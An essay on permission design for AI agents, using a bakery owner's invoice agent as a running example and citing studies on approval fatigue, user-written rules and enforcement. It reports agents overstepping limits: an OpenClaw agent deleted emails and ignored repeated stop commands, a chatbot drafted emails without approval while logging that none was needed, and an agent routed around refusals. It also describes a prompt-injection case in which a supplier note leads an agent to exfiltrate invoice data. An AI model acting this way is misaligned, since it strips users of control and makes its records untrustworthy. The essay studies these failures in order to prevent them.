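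A set-up helper could usefully borrow a distinction from OpenAI's Model Spec, which separates defaults that context can override from defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. If the owner's existing folders are all in French, the agent can name the new one in French without being told. But it should not switch on automatic payments unless she explicitly tells it to, however strongly her emails hint that she wants them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* outlines a version of the spec in which the advice to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions is itself a guideline that context can override.

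### Telling the owner what the helper assumed

The owner can correct an assumption only if she knows about it. Reporting all twenty-four would probably be the least useful way to tell her, because she could easily miss the rule about payments between the date format and the folder name. The study by Elbitar and colleagues suggested that people often don't take in even a short explanation.

The helper should start with the assumptions that could hurt her most if they were wrong and that she is least likely to notice by herself. For the bakery, the message might be:

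> Nothing gets paid until you approve it. I only read email from your six suppliers, so I won't see bills from a new supplier until you add them. If I'm unsure about a bill, I'll hold it and text you, and if it's due the next day, I'll also tell your bookkeeper. You can change any of this. I also made 20 smaller choices, which you can see here.

The payment rule comes first because money is at stake, even though the default is cautious. The limit on email comes next because it could fail without her noticing. The folder name isn't mentioned, since she will see it the first time she looks for an invoice.

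A single short plan may also get more attention than a series of separate notices. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Some of this difference may arise because a plan contains more to disagree with.

Some assumptions are better disclosed when they first matter. Auto mode lets Claude read files outside the project folder unless the user has blocked this. The first time Claude's file tools try to do so, the software stops and lets the user choose whether to keep allowing it, block it from now on, or be asked again next time. The bakery's software could do the same the first time the agent tries to open an email from someone who isn't a supplier. Anything that can't be undone, such as deleting an email, has to be disclosed before it happens, because the weekly summary would come too late for the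 user to prevent it.

The list of assumptions should come from the software's record of the settings, because an agent writing it from memory will leave out any assumption it didn't notice making. Records of individual actions also need plain reasons. Kiro marks the actions it has approved for the user and gives its reason for each block. In most Claude Code sessions, the only reason Claude receives for a block is the fixed phrase "Blocked by classifier", which wouldn't explain the block to a baker.

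### Whose decision is a default?

A sceptic could object that the owner isn't deciding in any of these cases. If the developer chose the setting and she never looked at it, the developer made the decision, even if it is hers under the terms of use. The developer may also gain from it. Anthropic's announcement presents auto mode as safer than manual approval, but it also mentions that people at business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. Both claims can be true, and a company would have reason to like the increase in code changes even if the safety claim were doubtful.

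The usual reply is that leaving the choice blank wouldn't make it hers either. An agent with no rule about payments will still pay or not pay, depending on its training and the wording of her request. A published default has advantages over this. OpenAI defends its own defaults by arguing that they make a model's behaviour more predictable than working out each answer from general principles would. The owner, or someone advising her, can also look up a default and object to it, which they can't do with whatever an agent will improvise.

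The reply shows that somebody has to choose a default, but not that any default will do or that her silence counts as consent. With a narrow default, she loses only some convenience and can still widen the agent's access next week, whereas a wide default may let the agent read the sick notes before she learns that there was a choice.

A developer can fairly settle a choice for an inexperienced user if the setting is narrow and she can find out about it and change it without technical help. The developer should also leave alone any choice she has already made. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default, users who had set a different mode kept it and saw at most one prompt to switch.

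## The effects of asking too often and too rarely

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission requests, and in August it put the figure at 97%. In the week of command-line sessions that Giri and Raina describe, Amazon's Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of the requests. Users had turned off permission requests from the start in 13.4% of Kiro sessions and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions.

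A high approval rate doesn't prove that a user has stopped reading the requests, though people often cite figures like these as evidence of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many approval requests. A bakery owner who taps "Approve" forty times a day may well stop reading. But an agent that asks less often can do harm in other ways.

### What a high approval rate can mean

An approval rate of 97% could come from tired users, or from careful users whose agent seldom requests anything bad. Suppose the bakery's agent makes 1,000 requests in a year, ten of them for actions beyond the task the owner assigned. If she reads every request and refuses only those ten, her approval rate is 99%. If she reads none of them but refuses 30 harmless ones because she is busy, her rate is 97%, which is lower even though she was less careful.

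Other evidence can help to tell these apart. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, suggest looking for four signs that a reviewer's attention is slipping:

- The reviewer spends less time on each request while the approval rate stays the same, or spends no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones.
- Disagreement with the agent becomes rarer.
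- The reviewer no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise.
- The reviewer misses errors that someone has planted as a test.

The owner may also have good reasons to review faster and disagree less often. She should need less time for her fiftieth dairy bill than for her first, and she will object less often if the agent has learned from her corrections. Planted errors give clearer evidence because the tester knows the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse.

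The most direct evidence of fatigue comes from Anthropic's experiment with planted errors. Paid testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic reviewer did equally well throughout, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.

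Fatigue also can't be the whole problem, because even early in a session testers let through about five in six dangerous commands.

### Requests that people can't judge

Research on phone permissions found similar inattention years before AI agents. Android used to list an app's permissions when someone installed it. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the list. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant, so more attention alone would not have helped the rest much.

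*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people accept consent dialogs out of habit when they look like familiar boilerplate, and that how well security warnings work depends strongly on their design. The paper then tests how much the design of an agent's requests matters.

In one of their examples, which would also fit the bakery, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

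Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four versions of the approval screen:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
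| The same facts, with the overall consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Twelve decisions leave little time for fatigue, so poor information probably explains most of the difference between the short description and the full log. After adjustment, the effect of adding the statement could be anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Real users might do worse with every version, because they don't expect half of an agent's requests to be unsafe.

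People also took about twice as long to judge the better screens. An owner might spend half a minute on each of three requests a day, but she is unlikely to do that for forty. Too many requests and too little information therefore make each other worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had allowed all actions without review, and in 31, the request didn't explain what a command would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

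### When users write their own rules

Standing rules should reduce requests, since the user decides once for a whole kind of action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and some planning afterwards.

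The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. Seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Participants used one of three designs:

- **Approving every action.** The participant allowed or refused all 18.
- **Automatic review.** A model had judged each action before the study. It allowed eight and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
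- **Own rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| | Approving every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
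| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules got fewer approval requests than people asked to approve each action, but they also blocked less overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked about each action and 14.5 points less than people with automatic review. They took slightly less time than people asked about each action, but that difference could be due to chance. Necessary actions nearly always went ahead in all three designs.

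Most of the rules didn't settle anything in advance. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four categories. The table shows what happened to the overreach under each type of rule:

| Rule | Times chosen | Overreach actions covered | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do it automatically | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask me first | 114 | 199 | 133 | 66 |
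| Never | 16 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 140 | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked. For example, 17 of the 23 people whose rules led the assistant to ask about reading their private messages said yes, compared with 12 of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action.

Fatigue doesn't easily explain this, because the people who got the most requests approved the smallest share of overreach. Part of the gap in approval rates may arise because people who chose "never" got no requests, so the rates covered only the remaining people, who were more inclined to agree. But the figures for blocked overreach include everyone, and people who set their own rules still did worst. Perhaps setting rules made them feel already protected, though the study can't confirm this.

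### Why people choose "ask"

Choosing "ask" often made sense because participants' answers varied within a category. Before the task, they had considered two examples in each category, such as paying a small necessary fee and buying an optional extra. Their two answers differed in 66 of the 140 pairs, and 53 of those pairs led to an "ask" rule. But participants also hesitated to commit when they had chosen "do it automatically" twice or "never" twice, and only 11 of those 22 pairs led to the matching rule.

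Participants didn't always stick to firm answers they had given in advance, either. They later got requests for 56 overreach actions that they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. They may have had good reasons in those cases, but they weren't asked for them.

In Yan's figures, "never" rules worked best for private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so its ten "never" rules blocked 20 overreach actions and no necessary ones. The other six "never" rules covered spending, sending and deleting, categories that included both overreach and necessary actions. Those rules blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 necessary ones. The bakery owner could safely forbid access to her staff's sick notes, which the invoice agent never needs, but if she forbade all messages, the agent couldn't ask the mill for a missing bill.

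Some of the approved overreach may have done no harm. All 31 people with an "ask" rule for sending approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and they may have welcomed the offer. A user who says yes to a $12 insurance policy has authorised it, even though it wasn't part of the original task. But even without the airport call, people with their own rules approved 61% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 32% for people who were asked to approve every action.

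The study has other limits. Nothing real was at stake, and participants took an average of about 11 minutes to finish everything, including the questionnaires before and after the simulated day. The four categories were broad, and narrower ones might have led to firmer rules. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from approving every action was still statistically significant, but the difference from automatic review was not. Yan assigned participants at random at first, but later recruited more people only for the group with its own rules. The differences were larger in the original random sample, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, so the later recruits didn't create them, but that sample had only 16 people with their own rules.

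Participants reported feeling highly in control with all three designs, so a developer who asked them only about control would have missed the difference in protection.

### When the agent acts without asking

An agent that acts without authorisation can leave its user with regrets even when it does good work. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*. The students in their study rated the email to the professor 3.70 out of 5 for success, and most considered its content adequate or good. But when asked what was most confusing or risky about the task, all 20 mentioned that the agent sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview.

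One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review in case there was something to add or remove. So users may expect a review before the final step even when they have explicitly told the agent to take it. If the bakery owner says "pay the mill", she may still expect to see the amount before the agent pays.

The students didn't want to approve everything. Their wish to be asked first was close to the maximum for the email, but averaged between 2.40 and 2.85 out of 5 for each of the other four tasks. In one of those tasks, making a schedule, the agent also saved a file without mentioning it, which surprised eight students. A line in the agent's report would probably have been enough, without another approval request.

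The question about risk invited complaints, so the unanimous answer doesn't show that every student felt strong regret. The students also all did the tasks in the same order, using one agent that sent emails without a preview. Pochampally and colleagues argue that regret would be stronger outside the laboratory, because the students knew the email was going to a test account. That seems likely, but they didn't test it.

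Experienced users have similar complaints. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change a single project, and it changed others too. Another had refused several of an agent's requests, after which it stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. An owner who refuses to give the agent her login for the mill's website therefore needs to make clear whether she objects to sharing the password or to the agent using the website at all.

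### Why repeated approval is not a preference

The same researchers surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them, and 20.6% that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe their own habits favorably, so fewer may read requests carefully than said they did. The respondents volunteered through professional contacts and social media, so they may not be typical.

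Even so, about three-quarters of them said they took more care over requests to change or delete something or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it depends on recognising which requests are risky, and an inexperienced user may need the software to point those out.

Interviewees also described approving requests because a deadline was close or they had already seen many similar ones. The researchers conclude that repeatedly clicking "allow" is not enough evidence that a user wants the same decision made automatically in future. This is a problem for any system that learns permissions from past choices, such as the one built by Wu and colleagues. If a busy owner approves twenty payments without looking, the system may mistake her approvals for trust in the agent to handle payments.

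### Comparing the two errors

| | Asking too often | Asking too rarely |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner notices | The interruptions | The result, if she can see it |
| What she may not notice | That she has stopped reading, and what she approved as a result | A private letter the agent opened, or a message it sent in her name |
| When she finds out | Immediately for the interruptions, but perhaps never for a bad approval | Often after the job is finished |
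| What she can undo | She can reduce the requests, but may not be able to recall a payment she approved | A saved file, but not a sent email |

Needless questions are annoying but usually do little harm by themselves. The experienced users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues rated them far less serious than consequential steps taken without asking. Needless questions are also easy to complain about, so developers hear about them. Kiro's developers cite such complaints as a reason for introducing automatic review. Developers may not hear about steps an agent takes without asking, because users can't complain about something they don't know happened, such as an agent reading their bank letters.

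Errors from asking too rarely also tend to be discovered late. Zhou and colleagues found that current agents typically work from start to finish and that users inspect only the final result. Someone else may notice an error before the user does, as the mill would if the bakery's agent sent it a rude query about a short delivery.

Asking too often can also lead to asking too rarely, because a user who is tired of requests may turn them all off, including the important ones. If she leaves them on but stops reading them, she is no better protected, and there is now a record of her agreeing to each action. If the agent pays a fraudster after she taps "Approve", the payment will look like her decision, even though she never read the request.

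Whether asking too often is worse than asking too rarely depends on the step. If a step is harmful and irreversible, an unnecessary request is better than a missing one. For filing, the agent should act without asking and report what it did. The owner's attention is limited, so every request about filing makes her less likely to read the one about a new bank account.

### What this means for the set-up conversation

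Most of this evidence is about approvals during a task. It supports giving the owner few requests and enough information to judge each one. Answering six questions about her own business before the work starts is very different from reviewing fifty commands in a row. None of these studies measured whether attention declines over a set-up conversation, so they don't show how many questions she would answer carefully.

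There is less evidence about decisions made in advance. Felt and colleagues found that most people ignored a list of permissions shown just before they got an app they wanted. That is a reason not to end the set-up with a long list for the owner to accept, but we can't infer much from it about plain questions asked one at a time. The rules in Yan's study are closer to what a set-up helper would ask for. They suggest that people will answer such questions, but often in a way that puts off the decision.

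The helper should therefore explain what "ask me" involves before accepting it as an answer. Yan recommends showing users examples of the requests they would get and estimating how often they would come. For the bakery, the helper could say:

> You get about 60 bills a month, so I'd ask you about two a day. What would make you say no to one?

If the owner replies that she would refuse a bill for goods that never arrived or one with new bank details, the agent has two conditions that are more useful than a general instruction to ask. It could hold any bill without a matching delivery note and ask her about any change of bank details. She might then be happy for it to pay the dairy's usual bill without asking. Nobody has tested this follow-up question, and it won't help if she has no idea what could go wrong. In that case, the agent can show her a few sample bills, including a suspicious one.

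"Ask me" is still the right answer when the owner is likely to know something the agent doesn't, such as whether the mill has promised to make up a short delivery. It is also right for steps that need her consent whatever the agent predicts, such as the first payment to a new account. For access the job doesn't need, the helper should instead recommend "never" and explain that this won't affect the invoices.

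The plan to offer automatic payments after ten approved dairy bills also needs a safeguard, because she may have stopped checking the bills before approving them. Before making the offer, the helper could ask, "Have you been comparing these with the delivery notes?" If she says she hasn't, the ten approvals are no reason to give the agent more freedom.

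## Turning answers into limits that hold, and changing them later

If the owner answers one of the opening questions with "never pay anyone new without me," the agent has her instruction, but nothing stops it from paying someone new anyway. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a Meta researcher, even though she had told it what she wanted.

Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the set-up had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue then asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, when a long session fills the model's context window (the text it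 can take in at one time), the software compresses the conversation to keep going. Yue's instruction was lost in the compression, and the agent started deleting emails.

That explains why the deletion began, but probably not why it continued. Over the next few minutes Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", and the agent kept running commands. Either the software didn't deliver those messages in time or the model didn't act on them. A block on deletion in the email connection would have stopped the deletion in either case, because it doesn't depend on whether an instruction is in the model's context or whether the model follows it.

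In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic distinguishes written instructions, which influence what Claude tries to do, from permission rules, which the program around the model enforces. Even the file of standing instructions that Claude reads at the start of every session is only "context, not enforced configuration". In auto mode, the reviewing model blocks actions that break a limit the user has stated in conversation. But Anthropic warns that compaction can remove that limit too, and recommends a permission rule for anything that has to last.

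Instructions are still useful because they keep the agent from wasting time on actions the software will block. They also cover things that are hard to express as rules, such as how to word a complaint to the mill.

### One answer, step by step

Several words in the owner's sentence are open to interpretation. "Pay" could mean only bank transfers, or also card payments and direct debits. "Anyone new" could mean a supplier she has never used, or the mill with a new bank account. "Without me" might or might not let her bookkeeper approve a payment while she is away. The helper can take the stricter reading of the first two and tell her so, but it should probably ask about the bookkeeper.

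It then needs to write the answer as a rule that a program can apply:

- **Action:** sending money, or authorising someone else to collect it.
- **Condition:** the receiving account is not on the owner's approved list.
- **Decision:** ask the owner.
- **If she doesn't reply:** hold the payment.
- **Who can change the list:** only the owner, from her own login.

She said "never", but this is an "ask" rule because she wants to be able to say yes. The list contains account numbers because anyone can put the mill's name on a forged invoice. If the agent could edit the list, it could approve its own payments, and so could anyone who tricked the agent.

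The rule has to cover every tool that can move money. Besides the bank connection, the agent may also be able to use a card saved on the mill's website. Similarly, a Claude Code rule against one form of a command doesn't block the same program when Claude calls it in another form, and Anthropic cautions that such a rule is not a security boundary. Software would struggle to recognise every payment an agent could make by clicking through websites, so it is safer to keep the agent's browser signed out of the bank and free of saved cards.

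Before each payment, a program between the agent and the bank compares the account number with the list. More than one rule may apply to a payment. Claude Code checks rules that forbid an action first, then those that require approval, then those that allow it, and the first match decides. With this order, a $150 bill from a stranger would still need the owner's approval even if she had allowed all bills under $200. But she couldn't ban card payments in general and then allow them for the dairy, so she would have to narrow the ban.

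When the rule applies, she might see this:

> I've held a $1,140 payment to the flour mill. The account on the bill ends in 4471, but you've always paid the mill at the one ending in 0932. You asked me never to pay anyone new without you. Could you please ring the mill on the number in your own records before you decide?

Below the message, she could choose "Don't pay", "Pay this once" or "Pay and remember this account". The message repeats her own words so that she remembers why the agent has stopped and knows which rule to change if they no longer match what she wants.

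### Finding the tools a rule covers

A developer can label the payment tools by hand if there are only a few. But agents can discover new tools while they work, and a tool's name doesn't always make its effects clear. Yan, whose user study found that people mostly chose "ask" when writing their own rules, also built a program that labels tools automatically. It uses a language model to classify whether each tool can spend, send, delete and so on, based on the tool's name, description and list of inputs.

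Three people independently labelled 120 tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. It matched the human labels on the main action for 90% of those tools, but got the complete set of actions right for only 69%. This matters for a tool that mainly reads invoices but can also pay them.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. Using the model's labels, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have left alone. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. It didn't help more because only three of the 120 tools fell below the model's confidence threshold. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, the action label varied for five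 of them.

The tools were harder than a typical collection, but Yan didn't test descriptions written to mislead the model. Yan concludes that the labels are too unreliable to be a security boundary on their own. They could still help a developer draft a list of payment tools for a person to check, with any tool not on the list blocked or sent to the owner for approval. The labels can't show whether a payee is new, because they describe what a tool can do in general, not what it is about to do.

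### Effort, exact rules and predictable enforcement

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposals for letting users set their own permissions. It sorts the proposals by how the user states a rule, how the system translates that into an internal rule, and how it enforces the internal rule.

| How the user states a rule | Proposals | Bakery example |
|---|---|---|
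| Plain language | 6 | "Never pay anyone new without me" |
| Fixed options | 5 | New payees: always, once or never |
| Not at all | 5 | The system infers a rule from "deals with" |
| Labels for private and public data | 3 | Staff sick notes marked private |
| Structured rules | 2 | If the account isn't on the list, ask |
| Program code | 1 | A script that checks the account |

One proposal appears twice because it accepts both plain language and fixed options. Nine proposals apply the user's rule exactly as stated. In most of the others, an AI model translates the rule or predicts one. Twelve enforce their rules with ordinary software, which gives the same result every time. Several of the rest rely on a model's judgement or code that a model writes for each task.

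Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities: little effort for the user, rules with a formal basis, and predictable enforcement. They count 12 proposals that pursue the first, 11 that pursue the second and 12 that pursue the third, and conclude that none fully achieves all three. They consider AC4A and PRUDENTIA the closest, but AC4A doesn't define its rules formally, and PRUDENTIA keeps asking the user to decide. FORGE appears in their lists for all three qualities, but they don't explain where it falls short.

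They think a system with all three is technically achievable and are surprised that nobody has built one. It is difficult partly because the qualities can conflict. Plain language is easy for the bakery owner, but a program needs an exact rule, so somebody has to translate. If a model translates her words incorrectly, predictable enforcement means the software applies the wrong rule every time. Fixed options avoid the translation but may not include the rule she wants.

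Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most asked for approval often, and the usual alternative was review by a model that users could barely control. Even with email drafts set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes created a draft without asking, and its log recorded that no approval was required. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. They couldn't set any permissions for the browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, which opened Gmail freely. These products change quickly, so these faults may be gone, but an owner can't assume that a setting works as labeled.

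### Approvals of different breadth

When an agent asks to email an invoice to the bookkeeper, many products offer "allow once" or "always allow". The first means another request next week, while the second may let the agent email any file to anyone. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, present a system called ConLeash that offers choices in between. In the bakery, these might be:

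- this invoice, to the bookkeeper, once
- anything in the invoice folder, to the bookkeeper
- anything in the invoice folder, to anyone at the bookkeeper's firm

ConLeash describes each action by its source, its destination, whether the data is sensitive, and its effects, such as reading, writing or deleting. Call this description φ. If the user has already approved φ′, the new action can go ahead without a request when

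φ ⊑ φ′, meaning that source ⊑ source′, destination ⊑ destination′, sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ and effects ⊑ effects′

where ⊑ means "is no broader than". All four conditions have to hold. If the owner has chosen the second option, next week's invoice goes to the bookkeeper without a request. A sick note doesn't, because it comes from outside the folder and is sensitive. The sensitive label also follows the data, so copying the note into a new file wouldn't get it past the check.

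Users can write "never" rules in plain language too, and no later approval overrides them. A language model turns each one into a formal rule, and a separate request to the model produces test cases with the expected results. If the formal rule fails a case, the model tries again.

In 984 artificial sequences of actions, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of the harmless steps and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded what the user had approved. This mainly tests whether the software follows its own scheme, because the researchers derived the right answers by simulating the same approval process. It did less well with "never" rules. For example, it couldn't apply "never add external attendees to calendar events" because its rule language couldn't tell outside email addresses from internal ones. "Never pay anyone new" could fail for the same reason unless the developer gives the software a list of known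 accounts.

The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 actions that crossed a boundary, Claude Code's auto mode stopped six, and "always allow" stopped none. Li and colleagues point out that auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, rather than actions that cross a boundary. Many of the crossings may have been harmless.

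Sixteen people then tried both ConLeash and ordinary approval requests. They chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary version, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash. Before the study, 13 had said they used "always allow" just to get rid of requests, so narrower lasting approvals could help. But the main results don't compare how many harmful actions people approved with each version, and most participants already used agents at least weekly. ConLeash correctly translated and enforced 45 of the 48 "never" rules that participants wrote. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it, and a bakery owner could easily write a rule like that.

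Users can understand a broad approval only as well as it is described to them. Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the request can show everything that approval would allow. Similarly, an invoice agent could offer "anyone at the firm" as an option only if it can list who works there.

### Checking the rule before relying on it

The simplest check is to read a summary of the rule back to the owner. The software should produce the summary from the stored rule, because a summary of the conversation could repeat what she said while the rule does something else. For the payment rule, the summary could be: "I'll ask you before any money goes to an account you haven't approved, even if I recognise the supplier's name. Your bookkeeper can't approve these." If she expected her bookkeeper to cover for her in August, she can correct the rule now.

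Test cases can reveal mistakes that don't show in a summary. ConLeash's cases come from the same model as its rules, so one misunderstanding could affect both. Showing the owner a few of them adds an independent check. She may miss that a rule matches names instead of account numbers, but she will notice if the software proposes to pay "Flour Mill Ltd" at a bank in another country.

The helper can also show her how many past payments the rule would have held for her approval. Of last year's 720 payments, it might have held 19: 11 to new suppliers, six to suppliers that had changed banks and two refunds to customers. She can judge whether 19 requests a year are too many, which is hard to do without a number. The refunds may surprise her, because she never meant the agent to issue them, and she can then remove its ability to do so.

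She needs a trial run to see how suppliers will react to the agent's emails, because past payments can't show that. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleAgents*, built a system that organises university seminars by email and lets its user rehearse first. Language models simulate the speakers, such as a busy professor who rarely replies, and a day of correspondence takes a minute or two. Ten people tried it in a two-day laboratory study and rated the simulations useful for revealing problems (5.8 out of 7, rising to 6.5). One said that simulated requests for funding and changes of date had forced them to create rules for such cases.

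Two organisers then used DoubleAgents for three real events, after at least two hours of rehearsal each, and still approved every action themselves. Real speakers behaved in ways the rehearsals had not covered, and the organisers had to keep adjusting their rules. One organiser insisted that nobody should skip the simulation, and went back to it after starting real use because "real life is super complex".

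Yue had also done a trial run, but her test inbox was too small to trigger the compaction that caused the trouble, so the agent worked there for weeks without the problem appearing. The bakery should run its trial on a copy of the whole mailbox. It should also treat the agent's first days with the real mailbox as part of the trial, and keep paying and deleting blocked during that time.

A trial should also include attempts to break the rules. The helper can tell the agent to pay one dollar into an unlisted account and check whether the software holds the payment. The owner can press "stop" on her phone halfway through a job and see whether the agent stops. Michael and Roesner tested commercial agents similarly, by changing a setting, then requesting the task it should affect.

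### When no rule fits

The egg farm asks for a deposit for the first time, and none of the owner's rules mentions deposits. In DoubleAgents, a language model checks each incoming message against the existing rules and flags any message they don't cover. When a speaker asks to present by Zoom, the system asks the organiser, who types "Zoom is allowed." The system then adds a rule so it won't have to ask about the next such request.

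In a test on 100 messages, the model correctly judged whether to involve the user 93% of the time when given some examples and the existing rules, and 79% of the time when given neither. Choosing which existing rules applied to a situation was harder, with a best F1 score of 0.70. That may be good enough for suggesting an email that the organiser will read before it goes out, but a payment limit shouldn't depend on whether a model picks the right rule.

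Turning every answer into a rule can also apply it more widely than the owner meant. She may agree to the egg farm's deposit because she has known the farmer for years, but not want the agent to pay deposits to anyone else. Michael and Roesner criticise two proposals that update their rules from users' decisions with no way to prevent or undo the update. It is safer to treat the owner's answer as a one-time exception unless she chooses otherwise. Yan suggests watching for repeated approvals and proposing a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as one that covers a single recipient. For actions that are easy to undo, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. That would suit archiving an email but not paying a deposit.

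In the DoubleAgents study, participants were much more comfortable letting the system draft emails than letting it send them. Comfort with drafting rose from about 5.7 to 6.8 out of 7, and comfort with both drafting and sending rose from about 3 to 4.3. Comfort with letting the system send emails that asked a speaker for clarification barely changed. One participant explained that these emails usually fall outside the plan and the rules. All ten participants used generative AI every day, so the bakery owner may be warier than they were.

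### Rules that expire

How long an approval lasts is often hard to guess. In Claude Code, if a user chooses not to be asked again about a command, that choice carries over to future sessions in the same project, but a similar approval for editing files ends with the session. ConLeash can't express a time limit such as "allow for today".

Permissions should usually expire, while prohibitions should usually stay in force. If the owner lets the agent pay a chocolate maker in December, that permission can lapse in January with little harm, because the agent will ask next time. If "never open staff letters" lapsed, the agent could start reading them without anybody noticing. The software should warn her before a permission she relies on expires, because otherwise payments to the dairy could stop in a week when she is too busy to notice.

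### What a refusal covers

When a user taps "No", she may be refusing one payment, one method or the whole job, and products handle the refusal differently. In Claude Code, if the user selects "No" without a comment during the main conversation, the agent stops working and waits. If she adds a comment, Claude receives it as the reason and continues. When auto mode's reviewer blocks a step, Anthropic has Claude look for another method. That helps when the only problem was the first method, but it is the wrong response when the user objects to the goal.

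The bakery's agent could offer "Not this time", "Find another way" and "Stop this job". If she refuses to share her login for the mill's website and chooses "Find another way", the agent can ask the mill to email its bills. But if she adds "and stay off their website", this is again only an instruction. The software has to offer to save it as a rule that blocks the website, or the agent may visit it again next month.

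### Taking access away

Only six of the 21 proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Commercial agents generally do better, but in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the researchers found no way to withdraw access to a folder. A new session started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened. They concluded that users could permanently withdraw access only through the computer's own settings, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

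Claude Code lists every rule in one place, and removing a rule takes effect from the agent's next action, even while it is working. But the list is written for programmers. The bakery owner needs the same list in plain words: "Can read email from six suppliers. Can pay nine accounts, up to $500 each. Can't delete anything." Each line should have a button to remove it. Staged authorisation adds access in small steps, so the list may come to include more than she remembers agreeing to. The helper could show it to her every few months.

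She also needs a separate button that stops everything at once. It has to work from her phone and cut off the agent's tools directly, rather than ask the agent to stop itself as Yue's messages did. After that, she can disconnect the agent in her email account's settings and at her bank, which would cut off old sessions as well as new ones. To check, she can repeat a request that used to work, as Michael and Roesner did. If the agent can still fetch a new bill from the dairy, it still has access somewhere.

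## Training and testing agents to ask well

A developer can give a set-up helper a checklist and fixed wording for the riskiest questions. But the model still has to notice what is unusual about this bakery and decide when to ask about it. Models often guess instead, perhaps partly because of how they are trained.

### Why training can favour guessing

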